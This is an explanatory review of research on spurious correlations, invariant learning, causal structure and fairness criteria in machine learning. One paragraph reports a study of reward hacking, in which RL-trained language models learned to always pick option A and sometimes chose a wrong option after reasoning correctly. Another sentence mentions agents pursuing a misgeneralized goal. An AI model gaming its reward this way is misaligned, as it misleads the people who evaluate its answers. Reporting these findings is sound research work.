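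This reply successfully defends the theory, but Nastl and Hardt's practical advice still mostly holds for targets like theirs. If the new domain differs only mildly, using all the features is probably better. The next target may differ more than that, though, and some of the pneumonia detectors that Zech and colleagues trained did much worse at a new hospital system.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) offers another explanation for why non-causal features succeed. The data often lack some cause of the outcome. If this hidden variable also influences the observed features, and its distribution changes between environments, even the relation between the outcome and its observed causes can change. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. Adding a feature that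 carries information about the hidden variable improves the predictions, even if that feature causes nothing.

*When Shifts Happen*, the conference version of this work, reports results for five methods. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, was 69.9% accurate in new environments with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. This suggests that nearly all the improvement came from relaxing the definition of a cause. For three of the other four methods, the arguably causal set did slightly better than the full set.

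Some evidence does favor using causal structure to choose features. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal graph. Across three shifts in US census data (California to Texas, California to Ohio, and 2014 to 2018), the system kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. A rival that built features from correlations did worse than the original features in two of the three shifts. But CAFE uses causal structure only as a soft preference, so its success does not support a rule of discarding every feature that is not a cause.

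### Removing a feature that adds no information

One might expect that removing a feature is harmless if the core features already contain everything in it. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that this is wrong when there are too few training examples to determine the weights. In one of their examples, three core features determine both the outcome and a spurious feature:

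$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3.$$

The only training case has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = z_3 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this case perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in models of this kind. Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$ and $z_3$. With $s$, it puts a weight of 1 on each of $z_1$ and $s$, and 0 on the others.

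In a target case with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ and $z_3 = 0$, the right answer is 4. Here $s$ is 3, so the model that uses it predicts 4, while the model without it predicts 2. If instead $z_1 = z_3 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, the right answer is again 4, but $s$ is $-1$, so the model that uses $s$ predicts 0, while the model without it still predicts 2. Removing $s$ therefore hurts people who differ in $z_2$ and helps people who differ in $z_3$. We can't tell from the training case which people the model will be used on.

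Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks. They removed earrings as a cue for whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and identity terms as a cue for whether a comment was toxic. Average accuracy fell, but the change in accuracy for individual groups ranged from a 30% increase to a 7% decrease. Models that kept the features became much less accurate when those features were changed at test time. Removing one feature could also make a model rely more on another, as when a model that could no longer use hair colour became more sensitive to earrings. Training with additional unlabelled data recovered most of the lost accuracy without bringing back the dependence on the spurious feature.

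### Using colour after adapting to the target

If a feature's weight is outdated, one can update the weight and keep the feature. A few labelled examples from the target may be enough. Colour would match the label in about one of ten labelled images from the Colored MNIST test environment, and the chance of it matching in six or more is about 1 in 7,000. Telling a $q$ of 0.74 from one of 0.76 would take thousands of labels, but choosing the wrong feature there lowers accuracy by only a percentage point.

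Kostin and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for linear models. The number of labelled target cases needed to choose reliably between two candidate predictors grows as $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors in the target, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In their skin cancer example, four labels were enough for small and large shifts. At medium shifts, the procedure often kept bad candidates with four labels and did considerably better with eight.

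Eastwood and colleagues also cite work in which researchers retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on target labels and beat methods designed to learn robust features. This suggests the ordinary networks had learned the core features but weighted them wrongly.

More surprisingly, Eastwood and colleagues show that the target images do not always need labels. Their method uses the stable feature to guess the labels, learns how the unstable feature relates to those guesses, and corrects for the guesses being wrong some of the time. In Colored MNIST the correction is simple. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time, so colour will agree with the label guessed from shape at a rate of

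$$a = 0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5\,q.$$

Anyone can measure $a$ on unlabelled images. If it is 0.30, then $q$ must be 0.1, and the model can treat each colour as evidence for the opposite label. Its accuracy then rises from 75% to 90%, even though it learned from less accurate guesses. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, even a stable feature that barely beats chance is sufficient for this correction.

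The proof assumes that the errors from shape and colour are independent for a given label and environment. If smudged digits were both hard to read and more likely to be red, the calculation would give the wrong $q$. Real data may not satisfy this assumption. Reddy and colleagues note that ERM remained competitive with the method on a medical dataset not designed for this problem.

Someone also has to know which feature is stable. Suppose an analyst sees the pooled training data, where colour is right 85% of the time, and takes colour to be stable. In the test environment, colour and shape still agree in 30% of images. The same calculation, with the roles exchanged, implies that shape is right only 21% of the time. The model will keep following colour, with an accuracy of 10%, and the unlabelled images can't reveal the error.

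## Why training data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

The analyst who took colour to be the stable feature had some reason to, because colour predicted the label better than shape in the pooled training data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that neither a closer look at the same data nor a much larger sample would correct the mistake. It describes a second process for producing the images, in which colour really is the stable feature but the pooled data are exactly the same.

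### Two processes that give the same data

In the first process, the usual one for Colored MNIST, the label depends on the digit's shape and the colour depends on the label.

The second process swaps the roles of colour and shape, so colour causes the label and the label causes the shape. It picks a colour at random and sets the label to match it with probability 0.85. It then picks a digit whose shape matches the label with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second.

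| | Process 1: shape agrees with label | Process 1: colour agrees with label | Process 2: shape agrees with label | Process 2: colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Second environment | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Pooled | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

With separate environments, anyone can see which feature is stable across them. If someone mixes the environments in equal parts and keeps no record of which environment each image came from, only the bottom row is left, and it is the same for both processes.

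Even with equal averages, the two processes could differ in how often shape and colour are right together, but they don't. In the first process, shape is right with probability 0.75 and colour is right with probability 0.85 regardless of shape, so both are right with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. In the second process, colour comes first and shape follows, so the probability is 0.85 × 0.75, which is also 0.6375. In both processes, only shape is right in 11.25% of images, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Because the two labels are equally common in both processes, these four probabilities determine the whole distribution.

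An algorithm trained only on the pooled images therefore cannot tell the processes apart, however many images it gets. Suppose that in use the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A model that follows shape will be right 75% of the time if the first process generated the data, and 10% if the second did. A model that follows colour will score 10% and 85%. A model that uses both features when they agree and guesses at random when they conflict will score about 43% and 48%, which is worse than guessing without the image.

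### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Their first theorem assumes that some features, $X_v$, directly cause the label $Y$, that others, $X_s$, are spurious, and that the input combines the two without losing information. It also assumes that the data come from several environments, but that nobody recorded which example came from which. Under these assumptions, another process always exists that generates the same distribution of inputs and labels, but in which at least part of $X_s$ directly causes the label.

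The proof works by swapping the roles of the features. In the simplest case, with one feature of each kind, basic probability allows two ways to write the same distribution:

$$P(x_v)\,P(y \mid x_v)\,P(x_s \mid y, x_v) \;=\; P(x_s)\,P(y \mid x_s)\,P(x_v \mid y, x_s).$$

The left side corresponds to a process that draws $x_v$ first, then the label, then $x_s$. The right side corresponds to one that starts with $x_s$. A causal mechanism could carry out each step of the second process, because a suitable function of the earlier variables and a random number can reproduce any conditional distribution. So the second process is also causal, with an arrow from $x_s$, the old spurious feature, to the label.

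The theorem is this general partly because it does not restrict the form of the mechanisms. An analyst who assumed that the label depends on its causes in some simple way could rule out some of the rival processes. But that assumption would come from the analyst rather than the data, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to be more explicit about such assumptions. The theorem also does not establish whether the rival process is plausible, which matters a great deal for natural data.

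*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar result about goals. If two goals both fit an agent's training environment but diverge in new situations, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

### Colored MNIST and its twin

Lin and colleagues also built the second process as a dataset, which they call MCOLOR. Its training images look like those of Colored MNIST, but in its test set colour still agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape agrees only 10% of the time. They trained models on both datasets using four methods, of which only IRM received environment labels. The other three were ordinary training (ERM), Learning from Failure (LfF), which puts extra weight on examples that a simpler network gets wrong, and Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which is designed to reconstruct the missing environments.

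| Method | Colored MNIST, training accuracy | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, training accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment labels does badly on one of the two tests. Each method's training accuracy is nearly the same on both datasets, so a user could not have told during training which test the model would fail. IRM does reasonably well on both tests because it was given environment labels.

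EIIL is the most instructive failure because, judged on Colored MNIST alone, it seems to remove the need for environment labels. The method, described in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), starts from a reference model, usually one trained by ERM. It sorts the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the reference model's output and the label differs as much as possible across the groups. It then treats the groups as environments and runs a method such as IRM on them.

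In Colored MNIST the reference model mostly follows colour, so the ideal split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first group and always wrong in the second. Shape is right in 75% of each group (0.6375 out of 0.85 in the first and 0.1125 out of 0.15 in the second), so it looks perfectly stable and the final model uses it.

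All of these numbers are the same for MCOLOR. The reference model still relies on colour, EIIL produces the same split, and shape still looks stable, although colour now causes the label. Because EIIL behaves the same way on both datasets, it must fail on one if it succeeds on the other.

Creager and colleagues note that the ideal split requires either knowing the spurious feature or having a reference model that relies on it. When they reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST below 10%, shape became the better predictor, ERM relied on shape, and EIIL failed. When they supplied a reference model that used colour by design, EIIL worked at every noise level. So EIIL in effect assumes that ordinary training produces a model that relies on the wrong feature. That assumption is often reasonable for image backgrounds. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7% without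 using group labels. But it is still an assumption about the task, and the user makes it by choosing EIIL.

### What a model chooses when nobody else does

Every trained model ends up with some rule for the cases where the features conflict. If neither the data nor a person determines that rule, the learning algorithm's inductive bias does, meaning its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of bird photographs in which the bird's shape and the blue sky predict the label equally well, so the photographs alone don't determine what a network trained on them will rely on.

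Teney and colleagues measured the preference with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and an object or animal. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They tested the networks on collages where only one picture still predicted the label. In five runs of 32 networks each, all the networks used the handwritten digit, which was the easiest of the four to learn, and did no better than chance with the other three pictures. Changing the random seed or adding popular regularizers (extra terms in training meant to improve generalization) made no difference. Penalizing networks for relying on the same features as one another could push them towards other pictures, but someone then has to choose among the resulting models using information from outside the training set.

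The order in which a network learns features does not reliably show which ones are spurious. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, on Waterbirds, a network learned one shortcut faster than the core feature and another more slowly. A detector that flags whichever feature the network learns first would miss the slower shortcut.

We can call a feature strong if a model tends to settle on it when other features predict the label equally well. Strength in this sense depends on the model and the training method as well as the feature, so the same data can lead two models to different features. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration with language models in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave versions of GPT-3 a prompt containing sixteen labelled examples. In one case, all the examples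 labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on cases such as positive restaurant reviews.

Both versions of GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment. On tasks involving pairs of texts, the original tended to follow shallow cues, such as whether the two texts shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. Strong preferences were hard to shift. The instruction-trained version kept following sentiment even when Si and colleagues told it to use punctuation or added examples that ruled sentiment out. These models are long out of date, but newer ones still differ in which features they use.

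Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train ten language models on multiple-choice maths problems. The correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. On new problems with shuffled options, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with 67% for the same model after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy also fell, to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models, trained on the same problems with the same reward, still solved the new problems. This may be partly because a model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from the shortcut, but the researchers found that size alone did not determine which models learned it.

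A judge model found that in about two thirds of the test problems, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the right answer and then selected a wrong option, usually A. The shortcut had therefore not simply replaced the model's ability to do maths.

The training method also matters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with two methods that train on preferences between answers. The preference methods were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context, and no method was best everywhere.

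A model's preference among features seems to come partly from what it learned before the task began. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took facts that language models already knew, such as which continent a city is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that every European place went with "crab". They trained models on some of the places and tested them on the others. The models had no instruction to group places by continent, and the training examples were consistent with any answer for an unseen city such as Munich. Across 70 such relations and eleven models, the best predictor of success on new cases was how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original answers from the model's activations before the new training. Within each model, the correlation between the two was 0.87 to 0.92. Mehri and Schütze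 did not set two named features against each other, so their result doesn't show which one a model would favor. It does suggest that when a developer lets the model choose, its earlier training often determines the choice.

### Time, place and other auxiliary variables

A more deliberate way to break the tie is to use information recorded with each example, such as the date or location of a photograph. Lin and colleagues call this an auxiliary variable, $Z$. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that sorts examples into environments. It searches for the split on which the model's current features appear least stable, and trains the model to use features that remain stable across that split. If every image in the twin datasets had a date, and the first environment came before the second, splitting by date would recover the difference between the two processes.

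Not every auxiliary variable will do. Lin and colleagues give two conditions, stated in terms of $H$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once certain things are known. The first is that for every way of splitting on $Z$,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v).$$

Once the invariant features are known, in other words, the auxiliary variable must add nothing about the label. The second condition is that for each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is some split for which

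$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0,$$

so that at least one split shows its relation to the label changing. Under some further technical assumptions, the two conditions are enough for ZIN to find exactly the invariant features. They are also necessary. If the first fails, the method discards a good feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a bad one.

The first condition rules out any $Z$ that is a direct cause or direct effect of the label. It also rules out building $Z$ from the inputs and labels, or letting an algorithm assign each example freely to an environment, as EIIL does. A free assignment can use the label, and can then make any feature look unstable.

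Recording which environment each example came from helps little if the environments barely differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that without distinguishable variation in the spurious features, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In one of their settings, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples that number. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

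The experiments with real data mostly fit the theory. In one, Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite measurements outside Africa and tested them in Africa. ERM was 58.3% accurate, ZIN with climate as the auxiliary variable 62.5%, and ZIN with location 66.1%. They attribute the weaker ZIN result to climate failing the first condition, because climate itself carries information about land cover. EIIL scored 64.8%, which suggests that its assumption about ordinary training happened to hold here.

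Another experiment involved recognizing smiling in celebrity photographs in which smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN did not see gender labels. With one auxiliary attribute, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, including age, glasses and hair colour, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. One of the seven, high cheekbones, may not meet the first condition because smiling lifts the cheeks, so although the result is encouraging for the method in practice, it is not a clean test of the theory.

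Nobody can check the first condition from the pooled data alone, because doing so requires knowing which features are invariant. Lin and colleagues advise choosing the auxiliary variable $Z$ with some prior knowledge of how it connects to the label. For example, if a hospital used the date as $Z$ while a new treatment was changing how a disease responds to its causes, a true cause would look unstable and the method would discard it. Someone has to know enough about the disease to judge whether the date is a safe choice.

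### Are natural data ever this ambiguous?

The theorem does not depend on the matching percentages that researchers choose in the laboratory. Any distribution, even a lopsided one, has a rival process. With natural data, the rival is often one that nobody would believe, such as a process in which the sky behind a bird determines its species. People reject that process because of what they know about birds, which they did not learn from the photographs.

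The rival theory can also be an ordinary one. Teney and colleagues point out that the same photographs could be used for a task in which the labels refer to the background. For example, someone sorting pictures by habitat would want the model to use the sky and ignore the bird.

The objection is stronger when labels are accurate. If a bird's shape matches its label in every photograph and the background matches only in most of them, the exceptions are good evidence about what the label means. Creager and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training did well on Colored MNIST when there was little label noise. But relying on this evidence requires knowing that the labels are accurate, and the evidence is much weaker when the outcome itself is uncertain, as with a patient's recovery or a borrower's default. In those cases, even predictions based on the right features are sometimes wrong,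 and predictions based on a spurious feature can easily be wrong less often.

Accidental correlations also turn up in data that nobody designed to be ambiguous. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces the language model Tülu 3's tendency to include the phrase "i hope it is correct" when answering two-part maths problems to part of its training data, where the phrase appeared. When the researchers removed the phrase from those examples, the model never used it, and adding more examples without the phrase changed how often it appeared. Counterexamples can break such a correlation quite easily once somebody has noticed it and decided that it is unwanted. A developer who liked the modest tone could have trained on the same answers and left the phrase in.

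## How causal structure determines what the model must ignore

Suppose a developer decides that a model for judging product reviews should ignore whether a review is positive or negative. Veitch and colleagues show that this decision isn't enough to train the model, because the right training penalty depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. The penalties for the two cases are generally incompatible, and using the wrong one can make the model rely more on that feature.

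### Counterfactual invariance

People often test language models by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the prediction changes. Someone testing a sentiment classifier might replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" and expect the same answer. To state this requirement exactly, let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the variable that the model should ignore. Write $X(z)$ for the input we would have seen if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had been left alone. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ means that changing $z$ never changes the answer that the predictor $f$ gives:

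$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

For a positive shoe review, the counterfactual is the review the same customer would have written if they had disliked the shoes. Nobody sees that review, so nobody can check the definition directly. Deleting $Z$ from the input is usually impossible too, because sentiment affects the wording of the whole text.

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts according to what causes what:

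- $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that $Z$ does not affect.
- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part that has no causal link to the label, though $Z$ may affect it.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part with causal links to both.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the split with animal photographs, where $Z$ is the kind of landscape. The animal's pixels belong to $X_Z^\perp$ and the background to $X_Y^\perp$. The colour of a bear's fur belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, because it depends on both the animal and where it lives. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only $X_Z^\perp$. This definition doesn't require anyone to list the pixels or words in $X_Z^\perp$, which would be impractical for text.

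In one example, a model predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and $Z$ is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. This is causal prediction because the text causes the votes. Sentiment and votes may still be correlated because of product type, for example if people who buy books write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more readily.

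In the other example, the model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and $Z$ is the film's genre. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", known for romances, should not change the prediction. The reviewer's rating causes the text, so this is anti-causal prediction. Genre and rating may be correlated because fans of romantic comedies give all films higher ratings than horror fans do.

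### Two signatures in ordinary data

The predictions of a model that uses only $X_Z^\perp$ follow a statistical pattern in ordinary data, and the causal graph determines which pattern. Suppose that in a collection of film reviews, 80% of the romantic comedies and 40% of the horror films have good ratings. An ideal model ignores genre, uses only the reviewer's verdict, and is right 90% of the time whether the rating is good or bad. It will predict a good rating for 74% of the romantic comedies and 42% of the horror films.

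These predictions depend on genre overall, as they should, because the ratings do. But among films with good ratings, the model predicts "good" for 90% in both genres. The signature in the anti-causal direction is therefore that predictions are independent of $Z$ once we know the label, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. A penalty for not predicting "good" equally often in both genres would count against the ideal model. To avoid it, the model would have to make less informative predictions or infer the genre and correct for it.

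The situation is reversed for the helpfulness votes. Suppose all book reviews are positive, all shoe reviews are negative, and half of each contain concrete facts. A review has a 10% chance of being voted helpful, plus 50 percentage points if it contains facts and 30 if it is about a book. An ideal model uses only the presence of facts, so it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. The signature is therefore independence between the prediction and the sentiment, $f(X) \perp Z$.

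This time, comparing only reviews with the same label would be a mistake. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, 69% of the positive ones contain facts, compared with 86% of the negative ones. A positive review may have received its votes because book buyers are generous, while a negative one more often needed facts to get them. Requiring equal predictions for positive and negative reviews within each label would therefore penalize the model for ignoring sentiment.

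The causal direction has one more case, in which selection creates the association. Suppose a website deletes reviews that are both negative and unhelpful. The remaining negative reviews are all helpful, so they tend to contain facts, which links facts to sentiment in the data. Comparing reviews with the same label removes this link, so the signature is again $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. This signature holds only if the association is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know $Z$ and $X_Z^\perp$, the rest of the text adds nothing about the label.

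### Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration

Fairness researchers already had names for both signatures. If $Z$ is a protected characteristic such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Independence, $f(X) \perp Z$, is demographic parity, under which every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. Independence given the label, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, is equalized odds, under which those rates are equal across groups among people with the same true outcome.

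| How the data arose | Signature of an invariant model | Fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Equalized odds |
| The input causes the label, and a common cause links $Y$ and $Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z$ | Demographic parity |
| The input causes the label, and selection creates a purely spurious link between $Y$ and $Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Equalized odds |

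The criteria usually conflict, so an analyst has to choose among them, and the causal graph gives a reason for the choice. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that reason is a good ethical one.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add a third criterion, calibration. It requires that among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in every group. They describe a situation that fits each criterion:

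- A tool predicts reoffending, but its data record only crimes that someone reported and prosecuted. If race affects the chance of prosecution but not of committing a crime, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity.
- A model predicts disease from laboratory results. People who are ill are more likely to have had tests, and so, perhaps, are richer people, so the data are selected partly on the label. Here counterfactual fairness amounts to equalized odds.
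- A bank predicts loan repayment but has data only on its own customers, whose financial records and protected characteristic both affected whether they chose that bank. Here it amounts to calibration.

They tested this on census income data, adding an artificial protected characteristic and each kind of bias in turn. Each time, a counterfactually fair predictor met the matching criterion almost exactly, with a gap of at most 0.004 between groups. On the other two criteria, the gaps ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82.

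Anthis and Veitch built the causal structure into that experiment themselves. With real defendants, people could reasonably dispute the graph, and a different graph might require a different criterion. The counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch ask, without trying to answer, whether the counterfactual for a Black defendant is a world in which he was born to white parents, and whether those parents would have raised him in the same neighbourhood.

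### Meeting the criterion without being invariant

Every counterfactually invariant model shows the right signature, but so do some models that aren't invariant, because the signature compares groups of inputs while invariance concerns each input separately. A model might change its answer for many individual reviews when the genre changes and still show the signature, as long as the changes in each direction cancel out. In the fairness setting, Anthis and Veitch point out that one can achieve demographic parity by classifying some members of a group arbitrarily.

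Veitch and colleagues mention two other ways this can happen. A model may respond to values of $Z$ that never appeared in training, or a common cause of $Z$ and the input, missing from the graph, may mask the effect. They regard the signature as roughly the best substitute for invariance that can be obtained from observational data.

Anthis and Veitch obtain full equivalence between counterfactual fairness and the matching criterion by assuming "faithfulness", which rules out causal effects that exactly cancel. This is a common assumption about natural processes, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It seems less safe for a model trained to meet the criterion, because training rewards cancellation as much as real invariance.

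### Training with the right penalty and the wrong one

Veitch and colleagues turned the signatures into penalties and added them to the ordinary training loss. Both penalties use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two distributions differ. The marginal penalty compares the model's predictions for $Z = 0$ with those for $Z = 1$. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label. They used both to train BERT, an early language model from Google, on Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes.

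In one experiment, the model predicted a review's score, which is an anti-causal task because customers write the text to explain their score. The researchers gave each review a random $Z$ and marked common words according to its value, turning "the" into "thexxxxx" in one group. $Z$ matched the score in 30% of the training reviews, so the markings predicted the score. They then switched the markings and counted how often the predicted score flipped. With the conditional penalty, which matches the causal structure, the flip rate fell to 1.4%. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy.

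The difference was more serious with natural text. A second model predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing" and was supposed to ignore sentiment. This task is also anti-causal, because the product type affects what customers write. When the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa, models trained with the marginal penalty were more sensitive to the change than models trained without a penalty. Veitch and colleagues call such effects strange, but the film example suggests an explanation: when the label and $Z$ are correlated, a model can equalize its predictions across groups by detecting $Z$ and correcting for it.

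The experiments also varied how strongly sentiment predicted the label at test time. Ordinary models lost accuracy quickly, and on the helpfulness task they did worse than chance once the association strongly reversed. Models trained with the marginal penalty were the most robust on that task, while those trained with the conditional penalty were the most robust on the clothing task. These models were somewhat less accurate on the training distribution because they no longer used the correlation.

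### Useful information that an invariant model discards

A counterfactually invariant model cannot use $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, the part of the input with causal links to both the label and the unwanted variable. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, and it must be invariant to sentiment. Enthusiastic customers write longer, more detailed reviews, and the extra detail causes readers to vote them helpful, perhaps on every website. But the same customers would have written less if they had liked the product less, so the model has to ignore that detail.

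Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case error. It does if the association is purely spurious, because $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ then adds nothing, and the training data meet some further conditions. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether avoiding the unwanted variable is worth the loss of accuracy. A company that only wants to put helpful reviews at the top of a page should probably use the extra detail. A lender might refuse to use information in an application that was influenced by the applicant's sex, however well it predicts repayment.

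The penalties can also discard too much. The theory assumes that $X_Z^\perp$ is statistically independent of $Z$ except through the label, which fails if they have a common cause. In the product reviews, the type of product is probably such a cause. It affects the votes and the sentiment, but also the vocabulary, since book reviews mention plots and shoe reviews mention sizes. These words then predict sentiment even though sentiment did not cause them, so the marginal penalty pushes the model to ignore them.

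### Four relations and no universal rule

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) extends the argument to several unwanted variables at once, which it calls attributes. It distinguishes four relations between an attribute and the label. The table shows when the core features are independent of the attribute, assuming that those features cause the label.

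| Relation between attribute and label | Example | Independent overall? | Independent given the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The hospital that stained a tissue slide, in tumour detection | Yes | Yes |
| Causal (the label affects the attribute) | Backgrounds chosen to match the type of bird, in Waterbirds | No | Yes |
| Confounded | The region shown in a satellite image, in land-use prediction | Yes | No |
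| Selected | Sentiment, on a website that deletes negative and unhelpful reviews | No | Yes |

The proof that no fixed rule works for all four has two steps. First, a predictor that violates an independence the core features satisfy must depend on the attribute, so its error will change when the link between attribute and label changes. A predictor with the same error under all such shifts must therefore satisfy every independence that the core features satisfy. Second, no condition holds in every row of the table. Independence overall fails for causal and selected attributes, while independence given the label fails for confounded ones. Any method that always enforces the same condition must therefore fail on some dataset, even one with a single attribute.

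The result depends on the causal direction. An appendix to the same paper covers anti-causal tasks, in which the label causes the core features. For these tasks, independence given the label is correct for all four relations, so an analyst who is sure of the direction does not need to know which relation applies. But people can disagree about the direction even for a picture of a handwritten digit.

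Kaur and colleagues turn the table into an algorithm called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). A user states how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM adds the matching penalties to ordinary training. On a version of Colored MNIST where colour is a causal attribute, CACM reached 70.4% accuracy on the reversed test environment, compared with 30.9% for ERM and 50.0% for IRM. The best possible accuracy from shape is 75%.

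This comparison favours CACM, because CACM received the colour of every image while the other methods received only environment labels. IRM's score also depends heavily on the training set-up, and it was much higher in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. The comparison on the original Waterbirds dataset is fairer, since every method had the background labels. CACM's accuracy on the worst group was 84.5%, compared with 78.5% for the best of the other methods.

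The clearest evidence that the choice of condition matters comes from small NORB, a set of photographs of toys. The lighting depended on the type of toy, and Kaur and colleagues changed only the condition that the penalty enforced. Enforcing independence overall gave 72.7% accuracy, enforcing it among images with the same label gave 79.7%, and enforcing it among images with the same label and environment gave 85.4%. The last condition worked best because the environments contained different toys, so the core features varied between them. When the researchers increased the weight of a wrong penalty, accuracy fell below 40%, while the right penalty worked at every weight they tried.

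### Balancing the data instead

A developer might try to avoid choosing a penalty by rebalancing the data until $Y$ and $Z$ are unrelated. They can discard examples from the larger groups, or weight each example by $P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z)$, which counts common combinations less and rare ones more. This works well if the label causes the input and the association is purely spurious. After balancing, an invariant model's predictions are independent of $Z$ both overall and given the label, so the two signatures no longer conflict.

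Schrouff and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a strip of red or blue noise that predicted the label. Without balancing, accuracy was 93.7% on the training distribution, 71.7% when the noise did not predict the label, and 38.0% for the worst group. After balancing, accuracy was 88.0% when the noise did not predict the label and 83.6% for the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was only 55.5% when a second unwanted feature, a green cross, also predicted the label and the researchers balanced only for the noise.

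In the causal direction, balancing can create a new correlation. In the invented helpfulness data, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contained facts. If we reweight the reviews so that sentiment and votes are unrelated, those shares become 42% and 58%. A marginal penalty was right before balancing, but it would now count against the ideal model. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing first in this case.

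The case against balancing causal data rests mainly on the theory, because their experiment on review helpfulness gives it less support. When the spurious cue carried no information, the balanced model was more accurate than a model without full balancing, by 58.3% to 55.8%. They say balancing greatly reduced accuracy because the balanced model was 57.4% accurate on its own training distribution and the other model was 65.8% accurate on its own, but some of that 65.8% came from the spurious cue.

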